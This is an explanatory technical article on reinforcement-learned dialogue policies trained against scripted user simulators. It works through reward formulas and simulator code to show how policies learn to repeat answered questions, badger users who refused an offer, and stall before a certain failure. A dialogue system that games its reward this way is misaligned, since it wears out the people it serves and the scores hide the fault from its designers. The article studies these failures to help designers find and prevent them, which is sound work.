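# How dialogue policies learn to repeat, press and stall against scripted user simulators

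## How a dialogue policy is trained on a scripted user

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that does a practical job for a person through conversation, such as booking a table or selling a cinema ticket. Its dialogue policy chooses the system's next act based on the state of the conversation. Since the late 1990s, researchers have often built dialogue policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. In most of the conversations the policy learns from, a second program, called the simulated user, plays the customer. A scripted user is a simulated user whose replies follow hand-written rules, with or without some random choices.

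Suppose a scripted user has to find a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre of town. The system asks which part of town to search, and the user answers, "The centre." The system asks the same question two more times and gets the same answer each time. It then asks about food (Italian) and price (cheap) and offers a restaurant that fits, which the user accepts.

A person might well have hung up, but a training program typically records only whether the restaurant matched the user's wishes and how many turns the conversation took, counting a system act and the reply to it as one turn. This conversation is a success because the restaurant matched. Under a common scoring rule, which gives 20 points for success and subtracts one per turn, it earns 14 points because it took six turns. Four turns would have been enough, and would have earned 16.

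### Slots, dialogue acts and goals

A task's slots are the pieces of information it needs, here area, food and price range. A dialogue act is the meaning of a turn in coded form. The system's question about the part of town is request(area), and the reply is inform(area=centre). Training usually runs on these codes because a simulator can generate them more easily than sentences, as Frampton and Lemon (2009) explain in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*. One side effect is that "The centre, please" and "the centre, as I have told you twice" become the same act.

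Each simulated conversation starts from a user goal, which the simulator usually draws at random and hides from the system. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) gives an example from cinema booking: the user wants three tickets for a particful film tomorrow (the constraints) and needs to find out the theatre and the starting time (the requests). An agenda-based simulator, the best-known kind of scripted user, also keeps a stack of acts it has yet to perform. The conversation succeeds if the system meets the goal, which includes nothing about how the conversation went.

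### The decision process and the learning rule

The usual mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, define it by five elements:

- S, the set of states. A state is the system's record of the conversation so far, often just a note for each slot of whether its value is unknown, known or confirmed.
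- A, the set of actions, such as request(area) or the offer of a restaurant.
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The user's reply is the main source of uncertainty here, so in training the simulated user's rules largely determine P.
- R(s, a), the reward for the turn.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every turn it lies in the future.

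A policy assigns an action to each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the turns of the conversation.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so it matters a good deal what the designer includes in the state. If the state records only that the area is known, it is the same after one answer as after three, and no policy that relies on it can treat the two situations differently. Richer states are common. Gao and colleagues describe a policy whose input includes the last system act, the last user act, the slots filled so far and the number of turns, but that list has no count of how often the system has asked for the area.

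Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to find a good policy. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques for Reinforcement-Learning of Dialogue Management*, set it out as a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After every turn the program revises one entry:

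Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state before the turn, a is the action the system took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate; it starts at 1 and decays towards 0. During training the system mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but with probability ε it picks one at random, which is how it first tries a second request(area). When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q instead.

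### The reward of 20 minus turns

The scoring rule in the restaurant example comes from a common type of set-up. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, compared learning algorithms on PyDial, an open-source dialogue toolkit with an agenda-based simulator. Their final reward was 20 · 1(D) − T, where 1(D) is 1 if dialogue D succeeded and 0 if it failed, and T is its length in turns. They cut conversations off at 25 turns and set γ to 0.99.

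Other projects scale the reward differently. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) gives up to 2 for success, subtracts 0.1 for each turn and 1 for failure, and counts a conversation that runs past ten turns as a failure. A full success again offsets the penalty for twenty turns, but the PyDial rule has no separate penalty for failure and subtracts only for the turns taken.

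The learning rule assigns a lower value to repeating a question the user has already answered than to moving on. Once the user has first named the area, three turns remain, with rewards of −1, −1 and 19 (the last is −1 for the turn plus 20). Their discounted sum is about 16.6. Another request(area) earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged, so its value is −1 + 0.99 × 16.6, or about 15.5. A fully trained policy would therefore stop repeating the question, at least against a user who always answers the first time. It would learn to repeat the question only where doing so gains something, such as an answer the user withheld before.

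The score of 14 would not look odd in a log either. In the benchmark's Cambridge restaurant task without recognition errors, a policy handwritten by experts succeeded every time and averaged 14.0, which works out to six turns per conversation. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark's users can also ask for further details about the restaurant. Still, you can't tell from the average reward alone whether a conversation had six useful turns or four useful turns and two pointless ones.

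### Why researchers do not simply train on people

There are far too few recorded conversations to train a policy on them instead of a simulator. According to Schatzmann and colleagues, the annotated collections of the time held around a thousand dialogues each, while one system they discuss had on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible states. More recordings would not fully solve the problem, because they contain only people's replies to what the recorded system did. If a new policy does something else at the third turn, there is no recorded reply to it.

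Live users can reply to anything, but training on them would take too many conversations. Casanueva and colleagues trained each algorithm on 18 tasks, with ten random seeds per task, and evaluated it after 4,000 training dialogues, which adds up to 720,000 conversations per algorithm. The 4,000 dialogues were not excessive, since on the laptop-shopping task without recognition errors, their DQN policy's success rate in test dialogues rose from 61.9% after 1,000 training dialogues to 70.1% after 4,000. Frampton and Lemon add that real users cannot be expected to tolerate a system that tries different actions in every state, many of them unreasonable.

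Another reason Casanueva and colleagues give for avoiding live users is that people's mood and tiredness vary, which makes it difficult to compare algorithms fairly. That is a sensible concern for a benchmark. But tiredness is also part of why asking the same question a third time is a bad idea. A simulator without tiredness is more controlled partly because it leaves out the annoyance that repetition causes.

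Some groups trained policies on people instead. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues objected that relying on a simulated user creates a mismatch between training and live conditions, and that the simulator is itself expensive to develop. They used Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that applies what the system learns in one state to similar states and so needs fewer conversations. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues trained on human users again in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013). But training on people did not become the norm, and in 2022 Kwan and colleagues still described practice as training against a rule-based simulator, because real users are expensive and slow.

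Large language models have since changed how simulated users work, but researchers still use them for the same reason. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the prohibitive cost of human interaction and brings back the old agenda stack, which a language model now edits before it writes the user's reply. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulator on human conversations but freezes it before training the agent, so the agent still adapts to a simulator that does not adapt to it.

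### Repetition, pressing and stalling

Repetition is asking, confirming or offering something again when nothing relevant has changed. The second and third questions about the area are repetition.

Pressing, also called badgering, requires a refusal. The user turns down a table at nine o'clock and the system offers the table at nine o'clock again. Some simulators leave room for this to work. Frampton and Lemon describe the simulated user that Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert built for a flight-information system in 2000. Asked whether it would consider, say, another airline, it agreed with a fixed probability, which its designers had to set by intuition because their recorded dialogues contained no such question. By that rule a user who has just said no is as likely to say yes next time as one who has never been asked. (This follows from the rule; Frampton and Lemon do not report that the trained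 policy took advantage of it.)

A policy stalls when it adds turns that do not advance the task, and training has selected those turns because delaying an unfavourable end raises the expected return. The policy need not have a motive. For example, the database has no cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, and the system could say so, but instead asks about parking and then about a terrace. If the reward is 20 points for success minus one point per turn, delay before a certain failure only loses points. A large separate penalty for failure can reverse this, because discounting shrinks the penalty with every extra turn.

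Some repeated questions are useful, unlike these. Speech recognisers make mistakes, so a system that has recognised "centre" with little confidence should check it. Schatzmann and colleagues describe a graded rule. With high confidence the system folds the confirmation into its next question, with low confidence it asks outright whether the value is right, and with very low confidence it discards the answer and requests the slot again. That produces a second request(area), just like the fault in the restaurant example, but it is useful only if another answer could change the system's estimate of what the user wants. A list of dialogue acts will not always show whether that was the case, so anyone judging a policy also needs the recogniser's confidence at that turn.

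### What the simulated user's rules leave out

Reinforcement learning fits the policy to the user it is trained with. In the Q-learning update, that user affects only the reward r and the next state s′. A person's annoyance can therefore lower the value of a third request(area) only if it changes one of these, because the user leaves, stops answering, or gives a worse rating at the end. If the simulated user's rules include none of these reactions, the third question takes one turn, just as the first did, and any gain from it counts in full.

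Researchers have observed a different form of this mechanism in trained policies. In their survey, Schatzmann and colleagues reported on policies trained with three simulated users, all estimated from the same collection of human dialogues. Every policy tried to fill all the empty slots in a single turn by asking for origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat. The simulated users answered every question because none of them accurately modeled how far people cooperate. The researchers expected the same policies to do much worse with people but did not measure this. Twelve years later, Gao and colleagues described it as a common observation that a policy overfitted to one simulator may do poorly with another simulator or with people.

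The choice of simulated user still affects an agent's measured performance with newer language-model simulators. Zheng and colleagues tested one fixed agent on a set of retail customer-service tasks, varying only the simulated user's language model and the method of controlling it. The agent's success rate ranged from 32.6% to 64.4%.

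## What a scripted user does when the system repeats itself

A scripted user's rules determine whether repeating a question has any consequence for the policy beyond using up a turn. The rules are usually short enough to read, so you can work out the reply to a third request(area) by hand before training a policy. The agenda-based simulator is the place to start because the other scripted users in this section build on it.

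### The goal and the stack

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced this simulator in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the system cannot be sure of the current state, here because it may have misheard the user.) Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, added a method for estimating the simulator's probabilities from recorded conversations. In both versions the user's state S consists of an agenda A and a goal G, and the goal consists of constraints C and requests R:

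S = (A, G), where G = (C, R)

At the start, the simulator fills the agenda's stack by turning every constraint into an inform act and every request into a request act, and puts bye() at the bottom to close the conversation. When the system speaks, the simulator does three things:

1. For each item in the system's act, it pushes one new act onto the top of the stack. The choice of act depends only on that item and the goal, and everything already on the stack stays where it was.
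2. It cleans up, deleting duplicates, empty acts and questions the system has already answered.
3. It pops n acts off the top, and these are the user's reply. The number n represents how much initiative the user takes. The 2007 version allows any probability distribution that favours small values.

Schatzmann and Young consider it an advantage that this user keeps pursuing its goal "even when the system appears to be aimless". Policies often begin training by choosing acts at random, so a user who hung up at the first pointless question would end most early conversations before the policy could learn much from them. But the user remains just as tolerant when the policy is fully trained.

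### One question asked twice

In this version of the restaurant example, the user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre and also wants its phone number. We assume that a request for a known constraint always pushes the answer, and that n is 1.

| Step | What the simulator does | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fills the stack from the goal | inform(area=centre), inform(food=Italian), inform(price=cheap), request(phone), bye() |
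| First request(area) | Pushes inform(area=centre) and deletes the duplicate | The same five acts |
| First reply | Pops inform(area=centre) | inform(food=Italian), inform(price=cheap), request(phone), bye() |
| Second request(area) | Pushes inform(area=centre) again, with no duplicate to delete | inform(area=centre), inform(food=Italian), inform(price=cheap), request(phone), bye() |
| Second reply | Pops inform(area=centre) | inform(food=Italian), inform(price=cheap), request(phone), bye() |

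This trace follows from the published rules and is not a log of an experiment. The stack and the goal are the same after the second reply as after the first. Together they make up the user's whole state, so the user must treat the third request, and every later repeat, the same way as the second.

The published state has no variable for irritation or for how often the system has asked a question. Schatzmann and Young describe the agenda as a convenient record of the relevant dialogue history, which is accurate if "relevant" means what the user has yet to do. Once the user gives an answer, it is removed from the agenda, which then holds no record that the system asked the question.

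With a larger n, repeating a question can bring in new information. If n is always 2, the first request(area) gets the area and the food, and the second gets the area and the price. The system then has all three constraints after asking only about the area. Training on such a user puts less pressure on a policy to select the right questions.

Estimating a scripted user's probabilities from human conversations does not by itself make it react to repetition. Schatzmann and Young sorted each system item, together with the goal, into one of roughly 30 conditions, and used 160 conversations with 40 people to estimate how likely each of roughly 30 kinds of push was under each condition. The resulting simulated user might answer a request for one slot with the value of another, so the system may have to ask again. But a first and a third request for the same slot fall under the same condition if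 the goal has not changed in between. If people in the recordings became less cooperative by the third request, the estimate would mix those responses with their more cooperative earlier ones.

Schatzmann and Young guarded against repetition in the rule-based system they wrote for comparison. If two turns in a row made no progress, for instance because the user was repeating information, the system stopped asking and made an offer. A trained policy has to learn this kind of rule from the reward.

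A policy trained with a scripted user that never gets irritated can still work with people. In 2007 Schatzmann and colleagues tested their learned policy in 160 conversations with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 90.6% of the conversations, after 5.59 turns on average. The paper does not report how many questions were repeated.

### Refusing an offer

The simulator handles refusals much as it handles answers. If the system proposes something that violates a constraint, the simulator pushes a correction, such as negate() or an inform act with the right value. If the system repeats the proposal on the next turn, the simulator draws again from the same set of corrections, so the user may word the refusal differently but does not become firmer.

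Pressing can succeed only if the user's goal can change. In the 2007 version, a constraint can change, for example to "don't care", with a probability that may depend on whether the system has just reported that nothing in the database matches. Each such report gives the constraint another chance to change. If the designer sets the probability at 0.2 (an invented figure), about two thirds of users will have changed the constraint after five reports, since 1 − 0.8⁵ is 0.67. The user in the 2009 implementation never relaxes or modifies a constraint, and Schatzmann and Young acknowledge that it therefore cannot always reproduce what people do when the venue they want does not exist.

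### The ticket-booking simulator

Li, Lipton and colleagues built an agenda-based simulated user that buys cinema tickets, and released the code (*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, 2016). Li, Chen and colleagues then trained a deep Q-network against a simulated user of the same design (*End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, 2017).

In one conversation in the 2016 paper, the simulated user opens by asking for *Deadpool* tickets in Seattle. The person typing the system's turns then asks which city, and the user answers Seattle again without complaint. In another, a rule-based agent asks which film the user wants immediately after the user has named it, and the user repeats the title.

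These are observed replies. The paper prints the function that sorts the system's acts by type, but not response_request, the function that composes the answers to requests. In the printed function, unlike in the published agenda model, the user copies whatever it has just told the system into a record called history_slots. This user could therefore in principle detect that it has already answered a question, but not how many times, because the record has one entry per slot and a second answer overwrites the first. Reading response_request in the repository before training on this simulator would show whether the replies use that record.

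When the system asks about a slot outside the goal, the scripted user in the printed example replies "I do not care." If the system asks about something the user has to find out, the user responds with a question. For example, when asked which theatre it would like, it asks which theatre is available.

In a simplified version of the simulator for finding films, the user can give different answers to the same question. In one conversation the system asks for the critics' rating three times and gets 7.5, 7.5 and 4.0. In another, the user opens by giving a rating of 8.7 but answers 7.5 both times the system asks. Li and colleagues call this slot a common source of error in the simulator. Asking for the rating again is therefore not always a fault, because another answer may give the system information.

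When the agent declares the task complete, the user accepts the booking only if its own stack is empty and the tickets meet its constraints. In one published example of a failed dialogue, the rule-based agent books three tickets without answering the user's questions about the theatre and the starting time, and the user still thanks it. A closing thank-you in a log is therefore not evidence that the conversation succeeded.

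The example commands set the turn limit at 40, but the program counts the user's and the system's turns separately, so the conversation fails after about twenty exchanges, or twenty turns as the previous section counted them. It ends earlier only if the agent declares the task complete, so this user never leaves because of a repeated question. The simulator also scores a conversation as a failure when the agent correctly reports that no suitable ticket exists. Li and colleagues concede that one could call this a success, but say the choice makes little difference when comparing algorithms. The choice matters more for stalling, because the agent gets no credit for correctly reporting that there is no ticket.

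### The MultiWOZ agenda policy

MultiWOZ is a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services in Cambridge. *ConvLab-2*, an open-source dialogue toolkit, includes an agenda-based simulated user for MultiWOZ. The blog post *intro convlab2 user simulator agenda* (2021) reproduces parts of ConvLab-2's code, including a limit of 40 turns and a maximum initiative of four acts.

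*agenda.py*, a version of the same policy from the MADPL project, has both settings and the full rules. Its main functions also match those in *tatk.policy.rule.multiwoz package*, thu-coai's documentation of a related toolkit. But the blog's excerpt fills the stack slightly differently, so the rules below are certain only for *agenda.py*, and a ConvLab user should check them against the installed file.

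When the system repeats a request that the user has already answered, the user pushes the same answer again and gives it again. Unlike the published model, this user normally pops only as many acts as the system's turn has pushed, so it says only "centre". As long as the system keeps asking for the area, the user never reaches its own questions, such as asking for the phone number.

When the system requests a slot outside the user's goal, the user says it doesn't care half the time. Otherwise the request pushes nothing onto the user's stack, and the user goes on with the next act there. (Taxi pick-up and drop-off points have their own rules.) Each repetition has the same independent 50% chance, so the probability of at least one "don't care" is 50% after one request, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. In this case asking again does make an answer more likely, although the answer is of little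 use unless the policy needs the slot filled before it can proceed.

When the system makes a booking, the scripted user accepts it unless a value stated in the booking conflicts with the user's goal. Suppose the goal is a table on Friday and the system books Thursday. The user restates Friday every time the system tries Thursday, so repeating that booking never succeeds. But if the system's next booking act gives only a reference number, nothing in it conflicts with the goal, and the user marks the table as booked. The user keeps no record of its earlier refusal. A separate evaluator, which also receives the user's goal, determines whether the policy earns the success reward for such a booking.

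The user says goodbye when its goal is complete or when the step counter reaches 40. It can also leave when the system reports that nothing matches. If its goal has a second set of constraints, the user switches to those after the first report and leaves after a second if it had information to find out. A user with no second set leaves after the first report. The user responds to a failed booking in a similar way.

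The user in *agenda.py* treats a repeated system act differently in only one case. It leaves when the system tells it a second time that there is no such restaurant, even though this is often the correct response. The user will answer request(area) every time until the limit, so a policy can postpone the ending by asking about the area instead, though whether this helps the policy depends on the reward.

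### Where scripted users are still in use

Training on a rule-based user was still the norm when Kwan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, but practice in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. The tools are still available, though their documentation doesn't show that anyone has recently trained a policy with them. *ConvLab-2* lists an agenda-based user and a neural simulator, VHUS, alongside several system policies that learn by reinforcement. IAI Group's *Agenda-based simulator* documents another agenda-based user for UserSimCRS, a toolkit for simulating the users of conversational recommender systems. That user takes its next act from the top of the agenda if the system responds as expected, and otherwise draws one using probabilities from past dialogues.

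Some recent simulators keep parts of the older design, such as the agenda stack in *ARGUS*. Others add reactions missing from the goal-and-agenda state. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates four difficult behaviours in users of agents that complete tasks by calling software functions. One is impatience, where the user becomes more emotional after the service is delayed or fails. Neither work shows how many groups still train policies on fully scripted users, or for which tasks.

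### Questions to put to any simulator

Five questions cover most of what a policy could exploit. The answers may be in different files, since programs often handle the user's replies, the end of the conversation and the reward separately.

1. **Does it answer again?** Find the function that handles a request and check whether it reads anything besides the goal. Also check whether the answer is certain or a matter of chance, because if the user answers with a fixed probability, every repetition is another try.

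2. **Can it refuse for good?** Look for a random draw in the acceptance rule. The flight-information user of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert has one, so enough offers will almost certainly succeed. The user in *agenda.py* never accepts a booking that states the wrong day. Also check whether the goal can change, and whether the program judges success by the original goal or the changed one.

3. **Does a refusal change later replies?** It can do so only if the program stores something when the user says no. A list of rejected offers would be enough, or a lower chance of accepting the next one. If the program stores nothing, the user treats a second offer as if it were the first, and may accept a vaguer version of what it has just turned down.

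4. **Can it leave?** A limit on length is not the same as a reaction to the system's behaviour. Under a limit alone, twenty useful questions and twenty repeated ones end the conversation at the same point. PyDial's simulator also has a patience counter, which does react to repetition. Check what the program counts as a turn, because a limit of 40 can mean 20 exchanges.

5. **Does leaving cost the policy anything?** The answer is in the reward function. In *agenda.py* the user ends with the same goodbye whether it has everything it wanted or has run out of time, so only the reward can tell the two apart. If the reward has no separate penalty for failure, a user who hangs up costs the policy only the success it might still have had. Where success was already impossible, the hang-up saves the policy the remaining turn penalties.

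## Calculating when repeating, pressing or stalling pays

If you know a simulated user's rules and the reward, you can calculate whether one more question or offer raises the policy's expected return. Most of the examples below use PyDial's reward (20 for success, minus one per turn, no failure penalty). They count only the points still to come, because the policy cannot recover turns it has already used, so giving up scores 0. They also assume that the conversation succeeds as soon as the user yields, by accepting the offer or giving the missing answer. They mostly ignore discounting except in the case of stalling, where it matters. Numbers not attributed to a study are calculated from the stated rules. They describe the best policy, which training may not find.

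### A user who yields on a fixed attempt

Suppose a user refuses a table at nine o'clock four times and, by rule, accepts it the fifth time. The five offers use up five points of the 20-point reward for success, so pressing is worth 15. If the user accepts on the kth offer, pressing is worth 20 − k, which is better than giving up whenever k is under 20. With PyDial's discount factor γ of 0.99, the last offer worth waiting for is the 18th instead of the 19th.

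The learner has to repeat a refused offer by chance until the user yields before it can learn that repeating works. Lu, Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures*, trained a deep Q-network that chose among 11 acts and, at the start of training, picked one at random 30% of the time. If such a network does not already favour the refused offer, it makes that offer on about 2.7% of turns. Four repeats in a row then come up about once in 1.8 million tries, and a training run in that study lasted 100,000 conversations. A user who yields only after many refusals is therefore less of a danger than the formula suggests, unless the network favours the offer for some other reason.

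### A user who yields at random

Chance makes the exploit much easier to find, because some users yield on the first repeat. Let p be the probability that the user yields at each ask, whatever has happened before, and let V be the value of asking until the user yields. Each ask costs one point. With probability p it earns 20, and otherwise the policy is back where it started:

V = −1 + 20p + (1 − p)V, which gives V = 20 − 1/p

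The term 1/p is the average number of asks needed, so at p = 0.2 the average is five and V is 15. Persisting is worth more than giving up whenever p exceeds 0.05.

Making an offer has the same value after ten refusals as before the first offer, because the user hasn't changed, so if the first offer was worth making, the eleventh is too. The flight-information user of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert has this structure, since it agrees to an alternative with a fixed probability p. The incentive to press remains even though random replies make a scripted user less predictable and can make it look more lifelike. To remove that incentive by changing p alone, a designer would have to set p below 0.05, and the user would then almost never accept a first offer either.

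A turn limit does not help much. If the policy has time for only n more asks, the value becomes

(20 − 1/p) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p = 0.2 and five asks left, this is about 10.1. The second factor lies between 0 and 1, so the limit reduces the gain from pressing but never turns it into a loss.

When a simulator sets a user's willingness to yield once per conversation, each refusal lowers the chance that the next ask will succeed. In the PyDial benchmark, Casanueva and colleagues drew each simulated user's 26 behavioural parameters afresh at the start of the dialogue. Suppose (these figures are invented) that half of all users never yield and the other half yield with probability 0.4 at each ask. The first ask then succeeds 20% of the time, as before. Each refusal makes it more likely that the user is one who never yields, so the chance of success falls to 15% on the second ask, 10.6% on the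 third, 7.1% on the fourth and 4.6% on the fifth. The best policy asks up to four times and then stops. To do this, it needs the number of refusals in its state, and it may still repeat the offer three times, which a person might find rude.

### A user who may hang up

Now let the user leave with probability h after each ask, and let L be the points the policy loses when that happens. The user yields, leaves or stays, so

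V = 20p − 1 − hL + (1 − p − h)V, which gives V = (20p − 1 − hL) / (p + h)

With p at 0.2, the results are:

| Hang-up probability h | Loss on hang-up L | Value of persisting V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | −2.5 |

When L is 0, the top of the fraction is 20p − 1, which does not contain h. A hang-up that carries no penalty therefore never makes giving up the better choice, however often users leave. It does halve the value of persisting in this example, which can matter if the policy has another option. Suppose that offering a table at eight o'clock instead is worth 8 points. The policy presses for nine o'clock if the user never leaves, because pressing is worth 15 points, but switches to eight o'clock if the user leaves a fifth of the time, because pressing is then worth only 7.5.

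Giving up is better than pressing only when hL exceeds 20p − 1, which is 3 here. If the user hangs up a fifth of the time (h = 0.2), the policy must lose more than 15 points per hang-up. If it loses 20 points (L = 20), the probability of hanging up must be above 0.15.

L is easy to set wrongly because it is the loss compared with giving up. Suppose a designer notices many hang-ups and adds a 20-point penalty for every failed conversation. Giving up is also a failure, so L is still 0, but the gap between success and failure grows from 20 points to 40. The advantage of persisting over giving up becomes (40p − 1)/(p + h), which raises it from 7.5 to 17.5 in the example. Pressing is now worthwhile with any user who yields more than 2.5% of the time. A general failure penalty thus makes pressing more attractive, unless the policy can avoid the penalty by ending the conversation properly. It cannot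 do so in the ticket-booking simulator of Li and colleagues, where a correct report that no ticket exists also counts as a failure.

### Patience that wears out

A user with a constant hang-up probability still has no memory of earlier offers, so it is no more likely to leave after the fifth than after the first. If h instead starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with each ask, while p stays at 0.2 and L at 20, the immediate gain from an ask is 20p − 1 − hL, or 3 − 20h.

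| Ask | Hang-up probability | Immediate gain from this ask | Value of a plan to stop after this ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −3 | 2.23 |

The last column multiplies each gain by the chance that the conversation gets that far. The second ask happens only if the user did not yield to the first, which is in 80% of conversations, so it adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The third happens in 56% of conversations and subtracts 0.56, so the best plan is to ask twice and stop.

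The policy can find this plan by looking one step ahead and asking as long as the next ask gains points on average. This works because the hang-up probability never falls, so once an ask loses points on average, every later ask loses at least as many. This does not hold for the user who accepts on the fifth offer. Each of the first four offers loses a point, so a policy that looked only one step ahead would stop at once and miss the 15 points.

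The calculation also assumes that the policy's state includes the number of times it has asked. Without that count, a policy with a fixed act for each state must either never ask or keep asking until the user yields or leaves. In this example, never asking is worth 0 and continuing to ask is worth about 0.69, so a policy trained on a user whose patience wears out would learn to keep asking. About 41% of users would then hang up, compared with 8% under the two-ask plan. Anyone adding limited patience to a simulator should therefore check that the policy's input includes the number of asks.

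The best number of asks also depends on the shape of the patience rule. If the user always tolerates four asks and always leaves at the fifth, each of the first four gains 3 points, so the best policy asks four times. A sharp limit caps repetition but also rewards the policy for repeating up to the cap.

### Delaying a certain failure

Stalling needs nothing from the user except that it stays and keeps replying. The incentive comes from the discount factor γ. Let c be the cost of a turn and F the points the policy loses when the conversation fails, including the cost of the final turn. Failing now is worth −F. If the policy first adds n pointless turns, it pays for those turns, but the failure lies further in the future and counts for less:

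−c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿF

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards 0, leaving only the per-turn penalties, whose total approaches c/(1 − γ). Endless delay therefore gives a higher return than immediate failure when F is greater than c/(1 − γ).

The same threshold applies to any finite delay. Subtracting −F from the expression above gives (1 − γⁿ) × (F − c/(1 − γ)), and the first factor is positive and grows with n. So if delaying by one turn improves the return, delaying by two improves it more, and the policy does best to continue up to the turn limit.

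With γ = 0.9, c = 1 and F = 20, the threshold is 10, which is below F, so delaying the failure raises the discounted return. Ten extra turns raise it from −20 to about −13.5. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100, and the same ten turns lower the return to about −27.6. Without discounting, the stalled conversation scores −30 in both cases. A policy can therefore increase the discounted return it was trained to maximise while its average undiscounted score in the log falls.

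Published rewards differ considerably on both tests. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives 15 points for success and none for failure, with a limit of 15 turns. *BBQ-Networks* (2016), on cinema booking, gives 40 for success and −10 for failure. Lu and colleagues give 80 and −40 for the same kind of task. All three subtract one point per turn. In the table, the chance of success is the lowest p at which asking again is better than giving up, if the user never leaves. It equals c divided by the difference between the success and failure rewards. For the last column, F is the failure penalty.

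| Reward used in | Success | Failure | Per turn | Asking again pays if p is above | Stalling pays if γ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casanueva and colleagues | 20 | 0 | −1 | 5% | never pays |
| *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 15 | 0 | −1 | 6.7% | never pays |
| *BBQ-Networks* | 40 | −10 | −1 | 2% | 0.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | 80 | −40 | −1 | 0.8% | 0.975 |
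| *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* | up to 2 | −1 | −0.1 | 3.3% | 0.9 |

At γ = 0.99 none of these rewards makes stalling worthwhile, and at 0.95 only the one from Lu and colleagues does. They define a discount factor but do not give its value, so the published settings are not enough to determine whether stalling was worthwhile in their setup.

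The paper prints a conversation that looks like stalling. The simulated user opens by asking for tickets to *Zootopia*. After collecting the time and the city, the system asks which film the user is interested in, gets the answer, and asks again, seven times in all. Repeating the question to a cooperative scripted user gains no information, so the system may have been delaying, or the network may not have learned what to do next. Lu and colleagues use the conversation to show how their method recycles failures. They don't report which stage of training it came from, though failures are most common early in training.

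*Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024) provides similar evidence. The study trained policies on user goals in a planned order of difficulty and tested them at four stages, on 50 conversations each time. One policy had no successes at the first two stages, where its conversations averaged 35.2 and then 41.9 turns. Another succeeded every time at the first stage, averaging 24.5 turns, but failed every time at the second, averaging 37.4. A policy that was stalling would produce conversations this long, but so would one that had not learned how to close a booking. To tell which it was, you would need to know the reward and discount factor and see whether the policy moves towards an ending when success is within reach.

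### Asking again after a misheard answer

In the cases so far, repetition worked because it eventually made the simulated user give in or because it delayed the end of the dialogue. A system that may have misheard the user has a better reason to ask again, and whether it should depends on how much another answer would help.

Take a slot with two possible values, such as today or tomorrow, and a recogniser that gets it wrong 30% of the time. This is the highest of the three error rates Casanueva and colleagues used (0, 15 and 30%), although theirs apply to whole dialogue acts. If the system asks three times and goes with the majority, it is wrong when at least two of the three hearings are wrong. For independent errors, that probability is

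3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Taking the majority of three hearings cuts the error rate from 30% to 21.6% if the errors are independent. If the recogniser makes the same mistake each time, for example because the user's accent makes two words sound alike, the error rate stays at 30%. If errors are independent in half of all conversations and recur in the other half, the error rate is 25.8%.

Under PyDial's reward, raising accuracy by 8.4 percentage points adds 1.68 points on average if the whole conversation depends on this slot. Always asking three times takes two extra turns, which subtract 2 points, so it lowers the total reward. A better plan is to ask twice and ask a third time only if the two answers differ, which happens 42% of the time. This plan reaches the same accuracy with 1.42 extra turns on average, for a net gain of 0.26 points. When the same error recurs, the second answer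 always matches the first, so the plan loses one point without improving accuracy.

Lu and colleagues use a reward with 120 points between success and failure. With that reward, the improvement in accuracy is worth about 10 points, and the same plan gains 8.7 points if errors are independent but still loses one point if they recur. A simulator that draws errors independently will therefore overvalue asking again wherever real errors tend to repeat, and large rewards increase the overestimate.

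Common simulators appear to draw errors independently on each turn. The published function for Li and colleagues' 2016 simulator calls an error routine on every user turn, and nothing else in it carries an earlier error forward. In their 2017 experiments, they set the error rate for intents and slots at 0, 10 or 20% and had the simulator delete a slot, replace its value or confuse it with another slot. They found that replacing the value hurt the trained policy's performance most. This is also the error that getting another answer can best correct, as long as the next draw is independent.

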